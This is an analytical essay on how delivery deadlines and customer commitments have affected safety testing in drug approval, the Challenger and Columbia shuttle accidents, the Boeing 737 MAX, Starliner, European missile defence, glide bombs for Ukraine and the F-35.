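Officials also gain little by waiting, because few people notice the injuries that a refusal prevented. Frances Kelsey, who became famous for refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide, is an exception. In the release-time model, the developer gives too little weight to faults because other people bear the harm. An official may do the same because the harm comes late and is hard to trace to one decision.

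### The end of the year

Officials may also hurry to meet dates that have no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in many countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The researchers think the likely reason is that regulators try to finish pending applications before a break and review the last ones less strictly.

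In a brief for the Cato Institute (2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li give a reason to doubt that formal deadlines explain a December surge. Deadlines could produce one if companies tended to submit applications at the same time of year, but the targets differ between countries, at 300 days in the United States and 210 in the European Union. If many companies applied in late February, the American deadlines would fall just before Christmas, but the European ones would fall in late September. They also know of no country that formally evaluates its drug regulators on their output at the end of the year.

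Hard cases may again explain the adverse effects, because reviewers might put off the applications they like least until near the end of the year. A regulator could check this by having a second team re-examine the approvals from the last days of December. This would be far less burdensome than slowing down every review, because the dates are known in advance and few drugs are involved.

If desk-clearing is the right explanation, more time will not always stop an organisation from rushing its decision. For example, if a developer persuades its customer to move delivery from October to January, its managers may still try to finish before the holidays.

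### Time pressure in experiments

Researchers can avoid the problem of hard cases by assigning the time limits themselves. In the experiment reported in *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen, Lehtinen and Lassenius had 54 people write test cases for software and review a requirements document for defects. For each task, some participants worked under time pressure and others did not. Those under pressure did more per unit of time on both tasks. The researchers found no significant loss in quality and no significant effect on motivation or frustration. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods could be useful for well-structured, straightforward work.

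*A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2019) tested whether time pressure makes testers less critical. The 42 graduate students who took part wrote far more tests to confirm that a program met its specification than to show that it did not. Time pressure did not significantly change this imbalance. Testers may therefore need help looking for failures even when they have plenty of time.

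Both experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest loss of quality. They also used short exercises in which nobody had to decide whether to release anything. A manager with an unexplained failure three weeks before a promised date does have to make that decision. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that any time pressure ruins testing, but weak evidence about decisions at the end of a long project.

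### From review clocks to delivery dates

The drug deadlines apply to the FDA, which did not develop the product and makes no money from selling it. A company with a delivery commitment often runs its own tests, decides whether the results are good enough and gets paid on delivery. It has more reason than the FDA to save time and more ways to do it, since it can drop a test altogether. A contractual date therefore probably affects release decisions at least as much as the FDA's deadlines do, but the drug studies do not measure this.

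The penalties also work differently. Once a drug has missed its deadline, it can no longer count towards the FDA's target for the year, so the agency has much less reason to hurry. The FDA can also miss the deadline for one drug in ten and still meet its target. A contractor that pays a penalty for each day of delay is under pressure until it delivers, and if it has only one aircraft or satellite to deliver, it has no such allowance. This kind of contract need not cause a rush just before the deadline, but the pressure continues through any remaining testing.

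The 1992 act also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Contracts that set a delivery date do not usually provide extra staff for testing, so the drug studies may understate the effect of a deadline when no staff are added.

These studies leave out the benefits of deadlines. They compare deadline drugs with other drugs, so they cannot show whether patients as a whole were better off before 1992, when some waited longer for medicines that worked. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect of the deadlines may have been positive. Patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment have an unusually strong reason to want early release, but one AIDS activist who had worked for faster approval later regretted that toxic drugs had reached the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

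## What do accident inquiries say about commitments to customers and partners?

Accident inquiries can show what people said before a particular decision, because investigators collect memos and question those involved. The drug studies cannot show this, although they compare hundreds of approvals. Investigators recorded in unusual detail what the developers of two space shuttles, an airliner and a space capsule had promised, and what they knew when they went ahead.

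### Flights sold in advance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets.

NASA had sold cargo space on the shuttle to satellite companies and other customers. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the agency flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990, without the staff, simulators or spare parts to support them. Its promises to customers came to require it to fly a certain number of missions a year, on time.

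NASA also usually agreed when a customer asked for a different launch date, and never charged the penalties its contracts allowed. One request to move a communications satellite changed the cargo of four flights. When a main engine shut down on the launch pad, NASA moved that mission's commercial cargo to the next flight, which delayed the next three or four flights.

The staff who handled these changes also had to prepare the coming flights. An astronaut told the Commission that NASA would soon have had to postpone a launch because the crew was not trained. Before Challenger's last flight, technicians had taken 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. NASA held the main readiness review for that flight on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found damage to the seals of that mission's boosters, too late for the review to consider.

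The Rogers Commission wrote only that the promises "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The House Committee on Science and Technology, which investigated the same accident, concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launch operations. The Commission found no evidence of outside pressure, including from customers, to launch on 28 January, and everyone with a key role in the decision swore that there had been none.

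### The call on the eve of launch

NASA was a supplier to the satellite companies, but on the telephone call that night it was the customer, because Morton Thiokol built the boosters for its Marshall Space Flight Center.

Each booster came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Since 1982, NASA had classified the seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding a damaged seal, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior managers of the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

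On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had leaked past a seal on that flight than on any other. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the gap would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest complete motor test Mulloy knew of had been at 40°F. Marshall had also tested an O-ring twice at 30°F, but not in a real joint.

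At 5:45 pm, Thiokol first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a second call that evening, its head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He recalled that he may also have said NASA might not be able to launch until April with a 53°F limit.

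Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching.

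Lund later explained the reversal by saying that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they were not ready, which he could not do. No one could have met that standard. As the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearings, the other five joints of the same kind held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

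Mulloy pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing launch rules. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent, and none of those flights had launched in weather nearly as cold. The launch director learned of the call only after the accident and said he would not have launched if he had known about it.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is the clearest statement about a customer in any of the four inquiries, but it doesn't mention a delivery date or a penalty. The conclusion also rests on disputed testimony. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund's account is more persuasive than Mason's or Mulloy's because it explains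 why the recommendation changed when the test data had not.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody at Marshall went ahead with the launch believing the shuttle was in serious danger. In her account, people there had come to regard damaged O-rings as acceptable through years of earlier decisions. She called this process the normalization of deviance, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as the gradual redefinition of something anomalous as normal.

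Engineers came to accept O-ring erosion in small steps. The joint was not supposed to let hot gas reach the O-rings at all. When engineers found erosion, they calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. They then expected similar erosion on later flights, and accepting worse erosion required only a somewhat larger allowance. These judgements went through the official reviews, so the people who made them thought they were following the rules.

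Much of the testimony fits this account. Thiokol's managers relied on a calculation that a ring could erode three times as much as in the worst case so far and still work. Marshall no longer logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so senior managers did not learn of it through the reporting system meant to alert them. Even after the accident, Mulloy maintained that the launch had broken no rule and required no waiver. Marshall's managers also refused to wait until the afternoon, which is hard to explain if they thought disaster at all likely.

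But Mulloy's remark about April suggests that he was also thinking about the rest of the launch schedule. A 53°F limit would have applied to every later launch in cold weather, and NASA had 15 flights to make that year.

Lund's testimony is a more serious problem for Vaughan's explanation. He said that the contractor normally had to prove a booster was safe, and that the evening broke with this practice. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see cold as a normal risk either. By Boisjoly's account, they unanimously opposed launching. Gradual acceptance of risk explains well why NASA was still flying with that joint in January 1986, but the wish to satisfy a customer better explains why Thiokol changed its mind in half an hour.

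Vaughan argues that production pressure was part of the culture that made the anomalies seem normal. If she is right, a promised schedule can lower the standard for an acceptable result long before a launch, and postponing that launch would not restore the standard.

### The date for Node 2

A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and struck the shuttle's left wing. NASA analysts noticed the strike on film the next morning, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

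NASA's management set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2 to the International Space Station, in response to outside pressure. According to a passage of the Board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the White House and Congress had put the agency "on probation", and it had to show that it could meet its schedules or risk an early end to the station's construction. Managers dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. Some received a screen saver that counted down to it.

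Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers asked for an explanation but did not require it until after the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that schedule pressure had encouraged managers to accept performance below specification because earlier flights had succeeded despite deviations. Vaughan had made a similar argument about the O-rings.

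However, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the Board's report is not an independent check on her theory. The theory does have some independent support, because NASA accepted two unrelated faults in much the same way, 17 years apart.

Columbia was on a science mission that did not go to the station, so the delivery date for Node 2 affected it only indirectly. If NASA had declared the foam a danger in October, it would have had to solve the problem before flying again, which would have delayed every flight before Node 2. During Columbia's flight, managers also failed to obtain the images of the wing that engineers had requested. The schedule is a weaker explanation for this failure, since managers who sincerely thought foam harmless might have ignored the requests even without a deadline.

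### A rebate on the 737 MAX

According to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing agreed in a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the regulator required the airline's pilots to have simulator training before flying it. Southwest went on to order more than 200.

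The clause in Boeing's contract with Southwest gave Boeing a reason to avoid any finding that the new model would feel unfamiliar to pilots. It did not make longer testing more expensive, as a charge for late delivery would. The contract was only part of the incentive, because avoiding simulator training was also a selling point to other airlines.

The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might have a greater "certification and training impact". Staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had since made the software more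 powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the House committee found that it had not told the FAA about the slower result. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement caused by MCAS but not the sensor failure that would trigger it, or the alarms that the failure would cause at the same time. Boeing had therefore never tested whether ordinary pilots could cope with the fault as it would occur in service.

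In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two airliners, and 346 people died. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

The MAX case involves more deliberate conduct than either shuttle accident. Boeing employees discussed in writing how to describe the software in a way that would avoid extra training, whereas the O-ring erosion became acceptable without anyone setting out to hide it. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. The House committee emphasized commercial pressure but attributed most of it to competition from Airbus's A320neo, which was selling well. No document the committee published shows that Boeing would have tested MCAS properly without the Southwest clause. The clause does show that,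 two years before the meeting about how to describe the software, Boeing knew what simulator training would cost it.

### NASA's second carrier

Customers can want a supplier to succeed so much that they stop checking it properly. In 2014, NASA ordered crew transport to the space station from both Boeing and SpaceX to avoid depending on a single carrier. SpaceX's capsule was certified in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first flew with astronauts in June 2024.

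Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers got four working again and docked. NASA later sent the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts, whose flight was planned to last one or two weeks, returned with SpaceX in March 2025.

Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits to which Boeing had qualified them, and some thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes NASA's investigators, who wrote that the agency accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Shortly before launch, engineers also discovered that the propulsion system lacked the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings the capsule back to Earth.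 SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) traces this flaw to early in development.

The investigators named three root causes, all organisational: NASA had overseen Boeing too lightly, Boeing had done poor systems engineering, and the NASA office in charge had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers. In the announcement released with the report (NASA, 2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted the third point and said that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. That aim was NASA's own, as a customer, and had no deadline.

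For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was also less than six months from a planned launch. An eight-month test would have been hard to start in those months because it would have meant another postponement. Investigators quoted by SpaceQ said that being constantly close to launch had restricted efforts to reduce risk and worn out the workforce. Isaacman also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, according to Michigan Public (2026).

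NASA accepted the schedules Boeing proposed. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026), a summary by the agency's inspector general, calls them unrealistic and attributes NASA's acceptance to overconfidence in an experienced contractor. NASA also did not use its contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures there. A customer that relies on its supplier's dates without examining the supplier's data has little basis for knowing whether the testing is finished.

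Some participants in the debate over the astronauts' return felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal in 1986. This time the doubters prevailed, and the crew stayed behind. NASA had accepted too much risk with Boeing's capsule because it wanted two carriers. But having a second carrier also made the decision much easier, since the astronauts could return safely in SpaceX's capsule.

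The desire also affected how NASA classified the event. In a letter to staff quoted by EarthSky, Isaacman wrote that the costs were 100 times the threshold for the most serious class of mishap, but that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare one. NASA took 21 months to make that declaration. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (June 2026) reported that the next flight, without a crew, could still be a year away.

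### The launches that went well

All four inquiries found commercial or schedule pressure. How strongly this suggests that pressure causes accidents depends on how common such pressure is in projects that never have an accident, and nobody investigates those. The table gives the chance that four accidents picked at random would all come from projects under pressure.

| Share of all projects under pressure | If pressure has no effect | If pressure doubles the risk |
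| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 13% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% | 81% |

How strongly the four accidents suggest that delivery pressure raises risk depends on how common that pressure is across all projects. If three projects in ten are under pressure, finding it in all four accidents is nearly six times as likely when pressure doubles the risk of an accident as when it has no effect. If nine in ten are under pressure, the finding is only about 1.2 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. The second situation is probably closer to the truth in aerospace, where nearly every project has a customer and most run late. The four cases are also not a random sample, since they are well known partly because of what the inquiries said about pressure.

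Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six shuttle flights before Challenger, under much the same schedule, and all six returned safely. An investigator who studied any of those flights would have found the same waiver and the same schedule pressure, even though there was no accident.

Thiokol and Marshall made a small version of this mistake during their call. When somebody mentioned a flight at 75°F that had also leaked soot, temperature no longer seemed to separate good launches from bad ones. Flights with damaged O-rings had occurred at both ends of the temperature range, but a pattern appeared when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

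Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators read a warning. Thiokol's charts look decisive now, but Boisjoly admitted the night before Challenger's launch that he could not quantify his concern. Reviewers who criticised NASA's management after Columbia acknowledged, in a report published by SpaceRef, that hindsight affected their observations throughout, although they had written them all before the shuttle flew again. Documents from before an accident are more reliable evidence than memories collected after it. The 2013 Boeing minutes and Thiokol's charts are therefore stronger evidence than the 66 interviews behind the organisational findings on Starliner, because everyone interviewed knew how the flight had gone.

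The Rogers Commission did look at one project that had not failed. In May 1986, NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter from the shuttle's cargo bay, using a rocket stage called Centaur. If the shuttle had to turn back, the crew would have had to dump Centaur's volatile fuel. If NASA missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to be in position again. By January it had granted several safety waivers and was considering more. In the rush it had also left out safety improvements planned for the military version of Centaur. After Challenger, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add them.

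NASA cancelled the shuttle version of Centaur in June 1986 without flying it, so the Commission had no Centaur accident to explain. That makes this case good evidence that a fixed date changed decisions about safety, although Challenger may have made everyone more cautious by the time the Commission reported. The case does not show that the waivers would have caused an accident.

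## What happens when an ally has been promised a weapon by a date?

GAO audits the US Missile Defense Agency (MDA) every year, not only after a failure as accident investigators do, so its reports describe what happened to planned tests before anyone knows how the weapons will perform. The reports cover one large promise to allies, a plan to defend Europe against Iranian ballistic missiles, which President Obama announced in 2009 with a schedule.

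### A shield in phases

The plan had four phases, each aimed at longer-range missiles than the last. The table is based on GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019). The SM-3 is a family of interceptors that hit a ballistic missile in the middle of its flight.

| Phase | Missiles it should stop | Main new parts | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Short and medium range (up to 3,000 km) | Ships with SM-3 Block IA, a forward radar | December 2011 |
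| 2 | Medium range, with a stronger defence | SM-3 Block IB, a land site in Romania | December 2015 |
| 3 | Intermediate range (3,000 to 5,500 km) | SM-3 Block IIA, a land site in Poland | Due December 2018, later May 2020 |
| 4 | Intercontinental missiles aimed at the United States | – | Cancelled in March 2013 |

The first two phases both had delays and technical problems. MDA reduced what it delivered and how much it tested, which lowered confidence in the result.

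The Missile Defense Agency had more freedom to do this than most of the Pentagon. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2013), the Secretary of Defense let it postpone following the normal purchasing rules when it was founded in 2002, so it could meet a presidential order to field a first missile defence by 2004.

In April 2012 GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess how much the president's dates for deploying missile defenses in Europe were causing concurrency. The department agreed but never made the assessment. It said that technical milestones drove development, "not schedule declarations". Some evidence supports this. In 2018 MDA delayed the fire-control software for Phase 3 by three months, partly to analyse the results of two flight tests. But MDA also bought interceptors before it had finished testing them.

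### Production before proof

By 2013, three missile defence programmes had committed to production too early, and two more planned to do the same. Faults found afterwards in the first three were still disrupting production and flight tests.

MDA originally scheduled full production of the Block IB, the interceptor for Phase 2, for the summer of 2012. It delivered Phase 2 in December 2015 but did not get permission for full production until late 2017. In between, officials delayed the decision for more tests and design changes, and two test failures stopped deliveries. In January 2018 a routine check found a thruster that performed below its specification, and MDA stopped deliveries again. Investigators concluded after six months that the design had enough margin to cover the shortfall. MDA delivered 12 of the 36 interceptors it had planned for that fiscal year.

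A programme that no ally was waiting for fared worse. After North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, MDA sped up work on a new kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that strikes the target, for the defence of the United States. The original plan had tied production decisions to flight tests. The faster plan would have put more than half of the kill vehicles under contract before any had hit a target. MDA then found that some components would not meet requirements, and its estimate of the total cost rose by nearly $600 million. In May 2019 it told Boeing to stop all work. An urgent date can evidently lead to concurrency even when no one has promised it to an ally.

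### The interceptor developed with Japan

The United States and Japan began developing the Block IIA interceptor together in 2006. It can fly further than its own radar can detect, so using its full range requires tracking data from a radar elsewhere. In December 2017 Congress provided $451 million for 16 more of the interceptors. By then the Block IIA had hit its target in one of two attempts, and nobody had tried it with remote data.

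The first such attempt, in January 2018, failed because the third-stage motor did not ignite. MDA and the Japanese government convened a review board, which traced the failure to the device that lights the motor. The device has two chains of explosive pellets. Its manufacturer expects a missile to fire both at once, but the Block IIA's software fired them one after the other. The first chain was probably missing a pellet, so it fizzled and disrupted the second. If the two had fired together, the motor would probably have ignited despite the missing pellet. MDA changed the software and began scanning finished devices for missing pellets.

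The Pentagon's operational test office thought developmental testing should have exposed the problem before the flight. Until the interceptor had passed further tests, a senior Pentagon official allowed MDA to spend only $162 million of the new money, and only on parts that took a long time to make and had played no role in the failure. This kept production moving without MDA buying more copies of a suspect part.

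Three Pentagon offices, including the operational test office, wanted MDA to repeat the test in full against an intermediate-range target. MDA chose a simpler test against a medium-range target it already had, using only the radar next to the interceptor. This was cheaper and disrupted the schedule least. MDA judged the differences acceptable, although it acknowledged in its documents that a medium-range target was less challenging.

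### Eighteen extra months

The next table compares the flight tests MDA had planned for Phase 3 with what happened.

| Flight test | Original plan | Outcome by 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First interception | Spring 2016, one medium-range target | Succeeded in February 2017 |
| Second interception | Late 2016, one medium-range target | Failed in spring 2017 |
| First use of remote data | Late 2017, one intermediate-range target | Failed in January 2018 |
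| Simpler repeat | None | Succeeded in October 2018 against one medium-range target |
| First operational test | Spring 2018, two intermediate-range targets | Succeeded in December 2018 against one |
| Second operational test | Summer 2018, two intermediate-range targets and one medium-range | Moved to summer 2020 |

MDA had planned five interceptions of intermediate-range missiles, the kind Phase 3 was meant to stop, before delivery, but achieved only one. It also did not complete either of its planned tests against a raid, an attack by several missiles at once. The deadline was one reason for these gaps, but safety equipment at the test range also broke down before the December 2018 flight, and MDA had to drop one of the two targets.

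Phase 3 was late because construction in Poland fell behind. The contractor had missed milestones from the start, even though the contract required it to pay more than $125,000 for each day of delay. MDA tried to keep the 2018 date by overlapping installation with construction and cutting the time for installing and checking equipment from 16.5 months to 6.5. By March 2018 it had given up on that date, and it moved delivery to May 2020.

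In 2019 GAO recommended that MDA use the extra 18 months to test Phase 3 against intermediate-range missiles and a raid. The Defense Department partially agreed. It added two ground tests, in which crews and real equipment respond to simulated attacks. It said that flights had already demonstrated every function that needed a flight test, and that it had no spare money or time for more flights, "especially when that testing is not required to support delivery decisions". In October 2024, more than four years after the revised delivery date, GAO recorded that MDA had not added a flight test to demonstrate this capability.

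MDA had time for another flight test, but it had committed the target missile, test range, crew and money it needed to other tests. It had already postponed the first operational test to make room for one it had added. The construction delay in Poland did not free a target or a range in the Pacific. MDA also considered the flight testing for delivery complete, so it did not have to run another test before handing the system over. When MDA made its new schedule, the raid test was due at most five months after delivery. MDA could have put the test first by delaying delivery a little longer, but it treated the new date as fixed, as it had the old one.

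The department's case for ground tests has some merit. Five interceptions without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so even the full programme would not have established how reliable the interceptor was. Flights are useful mainly for checking the simulations, which can then cover far more attacks than MDA could stage. But GAO found that MDA would not validate parts of the simulation until after delivery, and warned that a single undetected error could distort the whole assessment. The simulations of a raid were the hardest to trust, because MDA had no flight against a raid to compare them with.

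Commanders also need to know how often an interceptor misses to use it well. If each one hits 80 percent of the time, firing two gives a 96 percent chance of stopping a missile. If each hits half the time, it takes five to do as well, so a stock of 20 interceptors would be enough for four incoming missiles instead of ten. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a software error in every interceptor would make them fail together.

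### A weapon tested only for safety

The United States promised Ukraine a new long-range weapon while Ukraine was at war. At a forum in Washington in April 2024, William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said a company had adapted an air-launched weapon to launch from the ground. The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been ‘Thrown Aside’ By Ukraine?* quotes him on the testing, "We said, look, just test for safety." He joked that the operational testing would be "non-cooperative with the Russians". The weapon then went to Ukraine, where it "didn't work".

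LaPlante did not name the weapon, but it was almost certainly the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), which Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab. It is a small glide bomb on a rocket motor, with a range of about 150 kilometres. The War Zone knew of no other American weapon in Ukraine that fitted the whole description, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also thought it very likely, according to Defense One (2024). A month later, Reuters' *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (2024) cited three people familiar with the problem who said that Russian jamming had kept many GLSDBs from hitting their targets.

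Jamming cannot be the whole explanation. By all accounts, Ukraine was using other American rockets and missiles effectively, although those weapons also relied partly on GPS. LaPlante listed tactics, training and organisation among the causes, and operational tests would have examined all three. A test range could not have reproduced everything the Russians would do, but crews working under some jamming would probably have run into some of the same problems. It is hard to judge how much time was saved by skipping the tests. The United States pledged the weapon in February 2023, and even without operational tests, its first reported use in combat came a year later.

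In March 2025 the United States was about to resume deliveries of GLSDB bombs to Ukraine with an upgraded version. Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*, citing Reuters, reported that the changes were meant to counter jamming and included stronger connections inside the weapon, and that testers had fired 19 of the bombs to assess the changes. Diakonov's *US resumes supply of modernised high-precision guided GLSDB bombs to Ukraine* (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had not used the weapon for several months by then.

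### The argument from urgent need

An ally under attack may have to choose between an unproven weapon and none. Ukraine had received fewer than 40 ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a longer range than the GLSDB, and had none left by the end of January 2025, according to an Associated Press report cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). The newspaper called the GLSDB "a poor stand-in", but it may still hit some targets. Combat use also shows testers how the enemy's jammers affect the weapon and how crews use it, which they cannot learn elsewhere.

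Suppose an ally can fire 100 bombs a month for a year, but a hidden flaw means that only 20 percent hit their targets. Four months of testing and repair would raise this to 70 percent.

- If the supplier sends the bombs at once and never fixes them, the ally gets 240 hits.
- If the supplier tests first and sends them after four months, the ally gets 560.
- If the supplier sends them at once and tests at the same time, the ally gets 640.

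If the design has no flaw, sending the bombs at once gives 840 hits and testing first still gives 560. A supplier choosing between the two should send the bombs untested only if it thinks the chance of a sound design is better than about 53 percent. But sending the bombs and testing at the same time gives the best result, or ties for it, whether or not the design is flawed, so urgent need is a good reason to deliver early but a poor reason to skip the tests.

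The example assumes a steady supply. If the ally has only 800 bombs, sending them immediately wastes many of the first 400, and the ally gets 360 hits instead of the 560 it would get by waiting. Early hits might still be worth more if the front is about to collapse.

It also assumes that crews keep using the weapon while engineers repair it. LaPlante said that people fighting for their lives will try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. A bomb that hits one time in five has about an even chance of missing three times in a row, so crews may abandon it before anyone has learned much about the fault. Crews also take risks to fire the weapon, and they can't weigh those risks properly unless the supplier tells them that it has tested only the weapon's safety.

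A small first delivery limits waste. Military Times' *Ukraine declares its first homegrown guided aerial bomb combat-ready* (2026) reports that Ukraine declared its first home-made guided glide bomb ready for combat in May 2026, after 17 months of work, and that the defence ministry had bought an experimental batch. The developers had to design guidance that could survive Russian jamming.

Urgent need is a much weaker argument for the missile shield in Europe, because Iran was not firing missiles at Europe in 2018. An interceptor may also sit in its launcher for years without combat to reveal its faults. Crews who lose faith in a glide bomb can switch to another weapon if they have one, but a city under missile attack may not get a second chance. The best reason to deliver an imperfect shield is that it may deter an attacker who cannot be sure it will fail. Deterrence could justify keeping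 to the 2018 date, but once construction had made the site late, it did not justify leaving the raid test until after delivery.

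## What happens when partners buy an aircraft that is still being tested?

Allies buy the F-35, a stealth fighter from the American company Lockheed Martin, for their own air forces and plan the retirement of older jets around its arrival. The missile shield that allies in Europe were waiting for, by contrast, would belong to the United States. According to Lockheed Martin (2026), twenty countries had chosen the F-35 by 2026. Many early buyers received aircraft years before testers had finished evaluating them.

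### One production line for many air forces

Production of the F-35 began in 2006. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon test office's review of fiscal year 2025, testers completed initial operational testing in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, the head of the programme put total deliveries at more than 1,100 by January 2025. Lockheed delivered 110 of those in 2024, so buyers must have had about 990 aircraft by the end of 2023, before the Pentagon made the production decision that operational testing is meant to inform.

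Lockheed builds the F-35 in numbered lots for American and foreign buyers. The contract for Lots 18 and 19 covers up to 296 aircraft for $24 billion, according to Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026). To stop production, the Pentagon would have to reopen contracts, cancel work at suppliers in several countries and delay deliveries to other air forces as well as its own. It could also lose the lower prices that come with large, steady orders.

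Continuing to build has drawbacks too. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes "major variance requests", a form of waiver in which Lockheed asks to deliver aircraft that do not fully meet the contract. Jets delivered since 2018 have had about 40 each on average. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 different variances were still open, some after 15 years.

Programme officials told GAO that the variances were largely due to their decision to produce the aircraft while still testing it. Durability tests, which simulate years of flying, revealed many of them. Some parts cracked or corroded early, and others needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Officials said most variances were low risk but could not produce data to support this. The number of closed variances slightly overstates progress, because the office can close one as soon as Lockheed has fixed the production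 line and started to repair the jets already delivered.

### A new computer that would not start

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that gives the F-35 a new main processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. Block 4, a later set of sensors, weapons and other improvements, depends on it. A test jet first flew with a version of TR-3 in January 2023, and Lockheed began producing jets with it that summer, leaving about six months to find faults in flight before production started.

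The processor's design was immature, and its supplier delivered too few units, many of them late or defective. Software developers then had to work around the hardware. In tests, the software did not start reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays had problems in flight.

In July 2023, the US government stopped accepting new F-35s that were meant to have TR-3 (Losey, 2026, *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog*). Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its plants, mostly in Fort Worth, Texas. As late as May 2024, test pilots reportedly had to restart the software several times in a single flight (TWZ, *F-35 Deliveries Finally Cleared To Resume*).

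The Pentagon approved full-rate production during this pause. It based the decision on operational tests that used jets and simulators with the older computer, TR-2. The new jets leaving the factory had a computer that no operational tester had evaluated, and customers were refusing to take the jets.

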